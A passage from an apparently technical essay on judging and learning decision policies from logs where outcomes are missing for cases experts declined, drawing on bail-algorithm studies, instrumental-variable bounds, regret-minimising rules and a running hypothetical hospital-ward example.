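In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this approach to bail in New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 who had a bail decision. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained a model on about 444,000 and tested it on the remaining 111,000. The model used age, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. It predicted failure to appear because New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will not return to court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

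Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released then failed to appear in court. The judges may have misjudged these defendants, or they may have recognised the risk and accepted it because they considered jail very harmful. If they knowingly accepted the risk, stricter judges should differ only in accepting less of it, so they should start by jailing the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release.

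To test this, the researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. These judges could have made all their extra detentions among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. The rest were spread across the range of predicted risk.

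The researchers then detained more of the lenient judges' released defendants on paper, in order of predicted risk, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges:

| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra detentions by judges | Resulting fall in failures to appear | Fall with as many detentions, by predicted risk | Extra detentions needed to match the judges, by predicted risk |
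|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

Jailing anyone at all reduces failures to appear, so the 18.7% fall alone is not evidence of good judgment. The stricter judges could have achieved the same fall with about half as many extra detentions by using the model's ranking.

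All of these figures use outcomes that the court recorded, but some of the gain might be due to the lenient judges. If they were unusually good at spotting dangers that the log omits, they would have already removed the worst risks from the group the algorithm started with. Kleinberg and co-authors tested this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were better at screening, the people released by stricter judges should have failed to appear more often than the model predicted. They failed to appear about as often as predicted, which is fairly good evidence that the gain came from the algorithm's ranking.

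### Releasing people whom judges jailed

The study's main result comes from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and decides every case. If it releases the same share of defendants as the judges did, failures to appear fall by an estimated 24.7%, from 11.3 per hundred defendants to about 8.5. Alternatively, the court could jail 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, with the same number of failures to appear.

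Both versions release some people whom judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This requires the log to be complete, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe how that assumption could fail. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the log doesn't record, and never release a young defendant who has one. The simulation would then assign young defendants with tattoos the failure rate of those without, making their release look safer than it is.

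The researchers offer two reasons to think that this problem is limited. First, most of the estimated gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are known. Second, a gain remained when the researchers recalculated it under much more pessimistic assumptions. At each level of predicted risk, the most lenient fifth of judges release a certain share of defendants, who fail to appear about as often as the model predicts. The researchers kept the model's prediction for that share and assumed that everyone else would fail to appear if released. Failures to appear still fell by about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original estimated reduction.

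Even this calculation depends on differences between judges. If every judge had released 73.6% of defendants, the pessimistic assumption would have applied to more people, and less of the gain would have remained. The researchers also ran the main simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties and estimated an 18.8% reduction in failures to appear and rearrests combined. Those data don't identify the judges, so the researchers could not use them to compare lenient judges with strict ones.

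The simulation also assumes that judges would do whatever the algorithm recommends. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomised field trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained. The 24.7% therefore estimates what the algorithm's decisions could achieve, and a court that only showed judges the scores might get a much smaller benefit.

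### A judge who releases everyone

Contraction can't go beyond the release rate of the most lenient judge. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) deal with the missing outcomes by imagining a judge who receives defendants at random and releases almost all of them. That judge's caseload would show the average risk of misconduct among all defendants, including those other judges jail. No New York judge is that lenient, so the paper extrapolates the average from judges with high release rates.

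Suppose misconduct occurs among 10%, 12% and 14% of the people released by judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%. Out of every 100 defendants, the most lenient judge releases 90, of whom 12.6 misbehave on average. If 16 would misbehave when all 100 are released, the 10 whom this judge jails account for the other 3.4, so about a third of them would misbehave if released.

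Without the line, the average for all 100 defendants could be anywhere from 12.6% to 22.6%, because anywhere from none to all of the 10 jailed defendants might misbehave. The extrapolation replaces this range with a single number by assuming that the pattern among existing judges continues up to full release, but it may not. If the most lenient judge jails only people who are very likely to misbehave, and eight of the 10 would, the true average is 20.6%, and the three observed points would be the same.

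Arnold and his co-authors don't need to assume monotonicity or model how judges decide. Judges can rank defendants differently and differ in skill, as long as the average relationship between release rates and misconduct continues up to a release rate of 100%. Researchers can check whether the answer changes when they fit a curve instead of a line, but only data from a judge who released nearly everyone could confirm the extrapolation.

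Researchers used differences between bail judges to separate racial discrimination from differences in risk. Judges in New York released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points would remain between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

The same extrapolation can help build an algorithm. A model trained only on released defendants learns from a group that judges selected. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extrapolated the average risk and how risk relates to race and to each of the model's inputs. They used these estimates to correct a linear model, and removed differences in predicted risk between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way. The corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1%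 lower than that of a conventional one. That figure covers all defendants, including those in jail, so it too depends on the extrapolation.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

In many courts, judges already see an algorithm's recommendation and can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether this discretion improves decisions, using 37,855 cases from 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and jailed 12% of those the algorithm recommended releasing.

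A judge might override the algorithm because of a different view of how many people to jail or of who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This comparison requires the average misconduct rate of everyone below the rule's cutoff score, including people whom judges jailed. The researchers estimated that rate using only defendants below the cutoff, extrapolating across judges to a hypothetical judge who would release all of them.

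An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, after adjusting for chance variation (standard error 6 points). The other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of defendants at random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The extrapolation has a limited effect on the comparison with the algorithm, because many judges release nearly all defendants with low scores and little extrapolation is often needed. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they made such assumptions about every jailed defendant and ignored the random assignment of judges, the share could be anywhere from 0%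 to 98%. The differences between judges therefore provide most of the study's evidence about their performance.

The comparison with random release is weaker, because it depends on the average risk of all defendants, including those with the highest scores, whom judges often jail. The straight-line estimate is that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, which is 13.2 out of every 100 defendants. That leaves 1.5 among the 17 in jail, so only about 9% of jailed defendants would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points for jailed defendants because they are only 17% of the total. The jailed defendants could therefore easily have been as risky as the released ones. The estimated share of judges who did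 worse than random release also has a large standard error, of 14 points.

The data are too noisy to identify every good judge, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the second lowered it by 1.5. Judges' performance also persisted. When a judge's early cases predicted misconduct one point above the algorithm's, misconduct in the judge's later cases was on average 0.69 points above it.

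The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and responded similarly to the recorded facts, so the difference probably lies in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Such noise may also help explain why a model that predicted New York judges' decisions did better than the judges.

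The better judges' results may also be partly due to the conditions they set when releasing people. At the same risk score, they were 12.8 points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If these measures prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from the measures rather than from choosing whom to release. Clinician B's extra night checks raise the same problem.

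### Do judges want something else?

The comparisons so far count only misconduct. A judge who releases a risky defendant may be bad at predicting risk, or may have another aim, such as keeping a parent with a child. An algorithm that prevents more missed court dates than judges do could therefore do worse on something else judges care about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and they chose to study bail partly because the law limits what judges may consider. They would not draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

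Judges might still consider more than the law allows. In New York, they might accept more missed court dates to jail people they consider violent. But Kleinberg and co-authors found that the two risks tend to go together. In their simulation, an algorithm trained only to predict failure to appear also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with different kinds of misconduct, and with each offence weighted by its estimated cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

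Judges may also want to avoid jailing too many people from minority groups. In the New York simulation, Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1% of the people the algorithm jailed and 88.9% of those the judges jailed. The researchers could hold the numbers of jailed Black and Hispanic defendants at the judges' level and keep nearly all of the reduction in failures to appear. These results, like those for rearrests, partly rely on imputed outcomes. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller disparities, which is evidence against the idea that the others were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

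Other aims are harder to rule out. The New York data don't include defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. It randomly assigned half of 16 judges to receive guidelines based on predicted risk, and those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. That is suggestive, but judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference, or because a guideline protects them from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Risk scores barely changed detention in the later field trial, which makes it even harder to infer judges' aims from how they respond to advice.

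Angelova and co-authors also compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age, education and severity of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so favouring one of these groups over another can't explain most of the result. Judges could still be favouring people for reasons that apply in every group, such as family responsibilities. In that case, as the researchers acknowledge, the judges would be falling short of their legal task without necessarily misjudging anyone's risk. A legislature that shared the judges' concern for families would have to add that concern to the algorithm's objective before concluding that the algorithm decides better.

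### Comparing whole sets of algorithms

A court that cares about both accuracy and fairness has many possible algorithms to choose from. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the best available trade-offs. It describes each algorithm by its error for each of two groups and by the gap between the groups on some measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm improves one of these three numbers without worsening another. The frontier matters legally because American employment law, for instance, can require an employer to adopt an equally effective selection procedure whose effects are less discriminatory.

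With selective labels, the missing outcomes affect every algorithm under comparison, so both the algorithm's errors and the frontier are uncertain. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives bounds on how well a particular algorithm performs. Liu and co-authors instead ask whether some possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. They can answer this without assuming anything about how judges chose whom to release, provided that accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means similar detention rates for the two groups. If no possible outcomes put the algorithm on the frontier, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

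One algorithm can be better than another no matter how the defendants jailed by judges would have behaved if released. Suppose that, in each group, judges always released two kinds of defendant, and that one in 10 of the first kind and six in 10 of the second failed to appear. An algorithm that jails 10 people of the first kind and releases 10 of the second makes 15 errors, because it jails nine people who would have appeared and releases six who don't. An algorithm that did the opposite would make five errors, by releasing one person who fails to appear and jailing four who would have appeared. Both jail the same number of people from each group, so they are equally fair on this measure. The comparison involves only people whose outcomes are known, because judges released all of them.

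Whether the algorithm is on the frontier may depend on the missing outcomes if the possible improvements involve the kinds of people whom judges usually jail. Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly, for any measure of accuracy or fairness, if they assume a complete log and strict overlap.

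## How can a policy be learned when the experts' reasons are hidden?

The bail studies mostly tested an already trained algorithm. Learning a policy from a log raises a further difficulty when the experts acted on hidden information. A policy has to choose a decision for everyone with a given record, so its developer needs to know the average outcome of each decision for that whole group. Comparing experts gives the effect of treatment only for compliers, the cases on which the experts differ. Unless the developer assumes that compliers are representative of everyone with the same record, the log gives only a range of possible effects, and the developer has to choose a policy without knowing where in that range the true effect lies.

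### Treating compliers as representative

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* gives an exact formula for outcomes that only one decision reveals, such as loan repayment. The formula also works for recovery under treatment on the hypothetical ward. Let X be the record, D be 1 if the patient gets treatment, Y be 1 if the patient recovers, and Z be a number that identifies the expert. The recovery rate if everyone with record X got treatment is then

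P(Y(1) = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The product DY is 1 only for patients who were treated and recovered. With two experts, the formula is the ratio of extra patients who were treated and recovered to extra patients who were treated.

To see what the formula assumes, suppose that patients with the same record differ in some hidden feature U. Let r(U) be their chance of recovery with treatment, and let d_A(U) and d_B(U) be their chances of getting treatment from A and from B. If a rota assigns patients to clinicians, then

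P(D = 1 and Y = 1 | B) − P(D = 1 and Y = 1 | A) = E[(d_B(U) − d_A(U)) × r(U)].

If the two factors on the right are uncorrelated, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Dividing by the difference in treatment rates then leaves the average of r(U), the recovery rate we want. So hidden information must not affect both how strongly a patient's treatment depends on the choice of expert and how the patient would fare. The paper proves that the formula is correct only if this condition holds.

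For A and B on the ward, the formula gives 70%, the recovery rate of their compliers under treatment. For B and C it gives 24/30, or 80%. The ward's patients have only one average recovery rate under treatment, so the assumption must be false for at least one of these pairs. It is false for both, because the true rate is 73%. The assumption fails because need determines which patients' treatment depends on the clinician and also affects their chance of recovery. An analyst with only A's and B's patients would have obtained 70% and seen no sign of a problem.

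Using all three clinicians at once doesn't fix this, because the result depends on how the analyst numbers them. If A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 75%. If B's and C's numbers are swapped, it gives 70%. The numbering would not matter if the assumption held for every pair.

The paper describes three situations in which the assumption does hold:

- The record contains everything that helps predict the outcome, so the hidden information affects only the decision.
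- Some hidden facts affect the decision and others affect the outcome, and the two sets of facts are unrelated.
- Every expert responds to the hidden information in the same additive way. For instance, a grey face might raise the chance of treatment by 20 percentage points whichever doctor sees the patient.

The additive condition is hard to satisfy when experts differ a lot. If one doctor treats 90% of grey-faced patients and 70% of the others, a doctor whose rate is 15 percentage points higher for both groups would have to treat 105% of the grey-faced ones.

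Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity*, introduced the original form of this assumption, for an instrument with two values. Hidden information must not make the instrument's influence on treatment vary with the size of the treatment's effect. This is enough to identify the best treatment rule, because the rule depends only on whether treatment helps or harms people with each kind of record. To identify the average outcome under a given rule, they use the stronger assumption that the instrument's influence on treatment doesn't depend on hidden information.

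They also show that, under monotonicity, an analyst can find the best rule for compliers without knowing who got treatment. On the ward, 75 of B's patients recover, compared with 69 of A's. If we know that B treats more patients than A, we can tell from those totals that treatment helps the compliers on average. We need the treatment rates only to calculate how much it helps. But a policy that uses only the log can't single out compliers, because their records look like everyone else's.

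### A range from each clinician

Even without the extra assumption, each clinician's patients limit what the recovery rate under treatment could be. A treats 20 patients in every hundred, and 12 of them recover. If A had treated the other 80, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the rate lies between 12% and 92%. The same calculation gives 33% to 83% for B and 57% to 77% for C.

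The rota gave all three clinicians comparable patients, so these are three ranges for the same number, and the true rate must lie in all of them. The lower limit is therefore the highest of the three lower limits, and the upper limit is the lowest of the three upper limits. In the paper's notation,

l(X) = max over z of E[DY | X, Z = z]

u(X) = min over z of E[DY + (1 − D) | X, Z = z].

The same steps work for recovery without treatment. The lowest possible average effect pairs the lower limit with treatment and the upper limit without it, and the highest possible effect does the reverse:

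| Clinicians compared | Recovery if everyone got treatment | Recovery if no one did | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 12% to 92% | 57% to 77% | −65 to +35 |
| B only | 33% to 83% | 42% to 92% | −59 to +41 |
| C only | 57% to 77% | 18% to 98% | −41 to +59 |
| A and B | 33% to 83% | 57% to 77% | −44 to +26 |
| A, B and C | 57% to 77% | 57% to 77% | −20 to +20 |

One clinician's patients always give a range 100 points wide, which can never show whether treatment helps. Combining A's and B's patients narrows it to 70 points, and adding C's narrows it to 40. Those 40 points come from the 20% of patients whom all three clinicians treat and the 20% whom none of them treats. Once C's patients are included, B's no longer affect the limits, because A's provide the most information about outcomes without treatment and C's the most about outcomes with it.

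We therefore can't tell from the log whether treating everyone is better than treating no one. Either policy could lead to a recovery rate anywhere from 57% to 77%. In each hundred patients, treating everyone instead of no one adds six recoveries among the middle 60. The effect on the other 40 depends on what would have happened if they had been treated differently. It could range from 12 more recoveries to eight fewer among the neediest 20, and from two more to 18 fewer among the least needy 20.

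These are the same limits an analyst would get for the two policies if need were recorded. The rota makes up for the missing information when we want an average for the whole ward, but it doesn't help a policy choose between patients. If need were recorded, a policy could copy C and treat the neediest 80, with a known recovery rate of 75%. When all the records look alike, a policy can only treat everyone, no one or a random share.

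The ranges require independence and exclusion, but not monotonicity. They can become narrower when experts rank patients differently. Suppose two doctors each treat half of their patients, and each treats the kinds of patients the other leaves untreated. All of the first doctor's treated patients recover, and none of the second's do. The first doctor's data imply that between 50% and 100% of patients would recover if all were treated, and the second's imply between 0% and 50%, so the rate must be exactly 50%.

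### Choosing when the effect could go either way

Suppose the hospital has only A's and B's patients, so the effect of treatment is between −44 and +26 points. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) compares several ways to choose. An optimist looks at the best possible recovery rates, 83% with treatment and 77% without, and treats everyone. A pessimist looks at the worst, 33% with treatment and 57% without, and treats no one.

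Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the loss from not having made the better choice. Treating everyone could lower the recovery rate by up to 44 points, while treating no one could miss a gain of up to 26, so the hospital would treat no one. Treatment actually helps by 12 points on average, so both this rule and the pessimist's lose 12 recoveries per hundred patients. This is consistent with the rule's guarantee, which is only that the loss will be at most 26.

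When a range lies entirely above or below zero, all of these approaches lead to the same decision. When it includes zero, Cui argues that no rule is best in every sense and suggests asking people how they feel about risk before making a recommendation.

Randomising treatment can reduce the largest possible regret. If the effect lies between a negative L and a positive U, treating with probability U / (U − L) minimises that regret. With clinicians A and B, this probability is 26/70, or about 37%, and the largest possible regret falls from 26 points to about 16. With all three clinicians, the rule treats a random half of the patients, and the largest possible regret falls from 20 points to 10.

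Patients and doctors may not accept having a lottery decide treatment. But a hospital that used one would be running a randomised trial, and could soon replace the range with a direct estimate. Cui suggests such rules as a starting point for systems that keep learning from new cases.

Pu and Zhang (2020), in *Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable*, use the regret approach to learn a treatment rule for patients with different records. They estimate a range for the treatment's effect on each patient and use it to label the patient "treat", "don't treat" or "uncertain". They then fit a rule, which can be as simple as a weighted sum of the patient's features, to minimise the average worst-case loss. Uncertain patients also affect the fit, because wrongly treating them could be more or less harmful than wrongly leaving them untreated.

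The analyst can also require the benefit to exceed some margin. Pu and Zhang, for example, ask which mothers should travel to hospitals with high-level intensive care units to deliver premature babies. These units may never do harm, but they have few places and can be far away, so a tiny benefit wouldn't justify sending everyone.

Pu and Zhang point out that collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. They also show that a worst-case rule is most likely to do badly when the ranges are wide, include zero and are centered near zero, while the true effects lie far from the middle. With A and B, the middle of the range is −9 and the true effect is +12, so the rule makes the wrong choice.

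Tailoring a policy more closely to individuals can make this worse. Cui constructs an example with two equally large groups, in both of which treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. There is no hidden confounding, but the analyst doesn't know that and relies on the ranges of possible effects. In one group, the effect could be anywhere from −29.3 to +30.7 points, so the regret rule assigns treatment. In the other, it could be anywhere from −30.2 to +29.8, so the rule withholds treatment and that group loses the 20-point benefit. If the analyst had ignored the groups, the range would have been −29.8 to +30.2, and the rule would have assigned treatment to everyone.

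Cui therefore recommends starting with a standard analysis and changing its recommendation only where the range clearly contradicts it. One example uses data on 3,010 young American men, with a nearby college as the instrument and higher earnings as the goal. A standard analysis recommended education beyond high school for 2,106 of them. The ranges reversed the recommendation for 53 men, 45 of them in favour of more education.

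This advice is sensible if hidden confounding is probably weak, but it would fail badly on the ward. The standard comparison there wrongly makes treatment look harmful, and the range of −20 to +20 doesn't rule that out, so the hospital would treat no one.

### Ten simulated loan officers

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* applies worst-case learning to predictions, such as whether a bank's applicants would repay a loan. If the chance of repayment for some kind of applicant lies between l and u, the paper calculates

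w = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0).

The model should predict repayment if w is positive and default if it is negative. For instance, if the chance of repayment is between 30% and 90%, w is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Predicting repayment could cause at most 40 more errors per hundred applicants than the better prediction, while predicting default could cause up to 80 more, so the model predicts repayment.

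For a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the log into several parts. For each part, use the others to estimate how often each officer approves applicants with a given record, and how often those applicants repay.
2. Calculate each officer's range for the chance of repayment, and keep only the values that lie in all the ranges.
3. Calculate w for each applicant. Its sign becomes the answer the model should learn, and its size becomes the penalty for getting that answer wrong.
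4. Train an ordinary classifier with these answers and penalties.

The analyst can use the exact formula instead by changing only how w is calculated. Estimating the ranges on one part of the data and training on another reduces overfitting, where a model learns patterns that occur in its sample only by chance.

The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loans. They knew whether each loan was repaid, so they could hide some outcomes and later check the predictions against them. They simulated ten loan officers and randomly assigned one to each application. Each decision depended on the officer, a risk score on file and a hidden variable. The hidden variable was the part of repayment that a model couldn't predict from the record, so it gave the officers real information that the bank's log lacked. The researchers then hid the repayment outcome for every loan the officers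 rejected.

In one set of simulations, hidden information affected approvals additively, as the exact formula assumes, while another set violated that assumption. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and measured accuracy on applicants whose outcomes they had kept for testing. The baseline was trained only on approved loans. Reweighting those loans to correct for recorded differences did about as well, as one would expect when selection depends on hidden facts. The method that used ranges did better, and its advantage grew as hidden information became more important.

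It also did better than the exact formula, even when the formula's assumption was true, probably because the formula divides by an estimated covariance that is close to zero wherever officers differ little. The ranges need only averages, which are easier to estimate.

The advantage was sometimes small. In a separate simulation with 10,000 invented cases, five decision-makers and three possible outcomes, the method with ranges was right 60.7% of the time and the exact formula 60.1% when the formula's assumption held, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When the researchers added moderate noise to the estimates, the exact formula was ahead, at 58.6% against 56.4%. The exact formula did worst when the noise was heavy and the assumption was false. It was then right 43.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the method with ranges.

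These experiments support using ranges when the exact formula is hard to estimate, but they are a fairly easy test. The officers followed simple equations, the assignment was perfectly random, and the data excluded everyone the real lender had rejected. The model also learned to predict an outcome, not whom to treat. On the ward, at least 57% of patients would recover with treatment, so a model could safely predict recovery for a typical treated patient. But at least 57% would also recover without treatment, so that prediction doesn't show that treatment helps.

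### What outside knowledge can add

Real studies can give even wider ranges than the ward's. In the influenza trial that Swanson and Hernán discuss, researchers randomly chose which doctors would receive a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Without the monotonicity assumption, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 64 in the share of patients who went to hospital with flu, had everyone been vaccinated.

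The range is so wide because it allows for extreme possibilities, such as every patient who refused the vaccine going to hospital if vaccinated. Swanson and Hernán instead assume monotonicity, and that at most 10% of never-takers would go to hospital if vaccinated and at most 10% of always-takers if not. These assumptions give the much narrower range, from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2. If the limit for never-takers is 5%, the range becomes a fall of 2 to 7 points, so vaccination helps.

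The conclusion therefore depends on whether 5% or 10% is the right limit for people whose outcomes with the vaccine were never observed in the trial. Doctors may have good grounds for choosing one, but the trial's data can't show which is right. The method also requires compliers, always-takers and never-takers to be well defined. Swanson and Hernán consider this reasonable for this trial but less so for studies of doctors' preferences.

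Similar knowledge would help on the ward. Suppose the clinicians are confident that at least half of the 20 patients whom C leaves untreated would recover with treatment, and that at most half of the 20 whom A treats would recover without it. The recovery rate would then be between 67% and 77% if everyone got treatment and between 57% and 67% if no one did. The average effect of treatment would be between zero and +20 points, so treating everyone would be at least as good on average as treating no one.

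Pu and Zhang also consider narrowing the range by trusting decisions that go against the instrument. On the ward, this means assuming that the patients whom even A treats benefit on average, and that those whom even C leaves untreated are better off without treatment. Both are true there, and they narrow the range to between −12 and +18 points. The rule that minimises regret would then treat everyone. But an analyst testing whether experts make good decisions can't start by assuming that they do. Many of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than the algorithm.

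Public statistics can supply a missing average without relying on experts' judgment. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied breast cancer among 54,746 younger women in a British health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and about 3% of those women had a cancer diagnosis. These figures alone don't determine the risk among the other 49%. The researchers assumed, from national statistics, that 2% of all the women would have cancer. Tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that, so about 1% of the untested women must have cancer too.

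The national figure serves the same purpose as the imaginary bail judge who releases everyone, but it doesn't show which untested women are at risk. To estimate that, Balachandar and colleagues use a statistical model of how recorded and hidden factors affect both risk and testing. They also assume that some features affect testing only through risk. For example, among women with the same risk of cancer, height might not affect the chance of being tested. They don't assume this about race, income, genetics or age, which could affect access to tests or doctors' use of them. In simulations that matched the model, both the national figure and the assumption about testing generally made its estimates more accurate.

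### Limiting how much the experts could have known

Analysts can also limit the strength of hidden confounding directly. The marginal sensitivity model, which Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use to learn policies, compares two probabilities of treatment. One is the probability p̃ given only the record, which we can estimate from the log. The other is the true probability p, given the hidden facts as well. The model assumes that their odds differ by at most a factor Γ:

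1/Γ ≤ [p / (1 − p)] / [p̃ / (1 − p̃)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If half of the patients with a given record get treatment and Γ is 4, a patient's true probability of treatment can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. For each policy, the analyst finds the values in this range that make it look worst, then chooses the policy with the best worst case. The method doesn't need an instrument, so it can work for a log that omits who made each decision.

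In the ward's pooled log, the recovery rate is 10 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones. If Γ is 1.5, so that the true probability of treatment lies between 40% and 60%, the range of possible effects already includes zero. Quite weak hidden confounding could therefore explain the apparent harm, so a careful analyst would not conclude that treatment is harmful.

But no finite Γ is large enough to describe the ward. All three clinicians treat the neediest patients and none treats the least needy, so the true probabilities include 100% and 0%, and the odds are infinite and zero. Using a finite Γ means assuming that hidden information never completely settles a decision. Gao and Yin suggest choosing Γ from domain knowledge or estimating it from data, and they allow a different value for each expert, because some may gather more information than others. Still, no one can confirm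 that the chosen value is large enough from a log that lacks the hidden facts.

### Comparing a policy with the experts it would replace

A hospital may not need to know exactly how well a new policy would work if it can show that the policy is better than current practice. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) points out that uncertainty about cases the two policies treat alike does not affect this comparison.

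Suppose doctors test 40 of 100 patients for a disease, and a model would also test 40. They agree on 30 patients to test and 50 not to test, so each would test 10 patients whom the other wouldn't. Testing a sick patient counts as a correct decision, and so does not testing a healthy one. Of the 10 patients whom only the doctors tested, two were sick, so the model would make six more correct decisions than the doctors (eight versus two). Nobody knows how many of the 10 whom only the model would test are sick. If none are, the model would make 10 fewer correct decisions than the doctors, and if all are, it would make 10 more. Overall, the model would make between four fewer and 16 more correct decisions than the doctors.

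Calculating a separate range for each policy and then subtracting would give anything from 54 fewer to 66 more. That calculation allows the 50 patients whom neither would test to count as healthy in the doctors' range and sick in the model's, which is impossible. Guerdan and colleagues' approach works with instrumental variables and with limits on hidden confounding, but it doesn't help with every measure. If the hospital cares only about the share of tested patients who are sick, those 50 patients are already left out of the calculation.

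A policy can also leave some decisions to the experts. Gao and Yin train two rules together, one that chooses a treatment and one that decides which cases to pass to a person. In their example, all patients have identical records but belong to one of two equally common hidden types. One type gains 2 points from option 1 and nothing from option 0, while the other gains 1 point from option 0 and nothing from option 1. Experts can partly tell the types apart and choose the better option 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2.

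In the log, patients who received option 1 gained 1.6 on average, so an algorithm that ignored hidden information would give option 1 to everyone. That would produce an average gain of only 1. With Γ set to 4, the method calculates that the average gain from option 1 might be as low as 1. This is less than the experts' known result, so the method leaves the decision to them.

The same reasoning applies on the ward. The rota shows, without any assumption about Γ, that 75% of patients recover under B. If everyone, no one or a random share were treated, the recovery rate could be as low as 57% and could not exceed 77%. If B could see every patient and do equally well, replacing B with an automated policy based only on this log could raise the recovery rate by at most two percentage points, and might lower it by 18.

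## What can a policy claim where experts agree?

In the hypothetical ward, every clinician treats the 20 neediest patients in every hundred and none treats the 20 least needy, so the log can't show how the first group would have fared without treatment or the second with it. A policy still has to either treat these patients or not, and to defend that choice, its developer needs a view about why the experts agree. The developer also has to find out where they agree, which is difficult when only one expert decides each case.

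### Finding disagreement when each case has one expert

Lim and colleagues use their measure of each expert's tendency to score groups of cases by how much the experts disagree. If D is 1 for a treated patient and f(X) is the chance of treatment predicted from the record alone, the score of a group S is

L(S) = Σₐ P(a | S) × max(0, average of D − f(X) among a's cases in S),

where P(a | S) is the share of the cases in S that expert a handled. The score counts only experts who treat more than predicted, because the others fall short by the same total.

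Suppose the ward's log included need. Among the 30 patients in the second group, the predicted chance of treatment is two-thirds. B and C treat all of theirs, so each is a third above the prediction, and each sees a third of the patients. The score is 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.22. It is also 0.22 for the third group, 0.17 for the two groups together, 0.10 for the whole ward and zero for the neediest and least needy patients. Because small groups tend to score highest, the analyst has to set a minimum size for the region, as a fraction β of all cases. The search then works as follows:

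1. Train a model to predict decisions from the record, ignoring who made them.
2. Starting with all cases, pick out the experts who treat more often than the model predicts.
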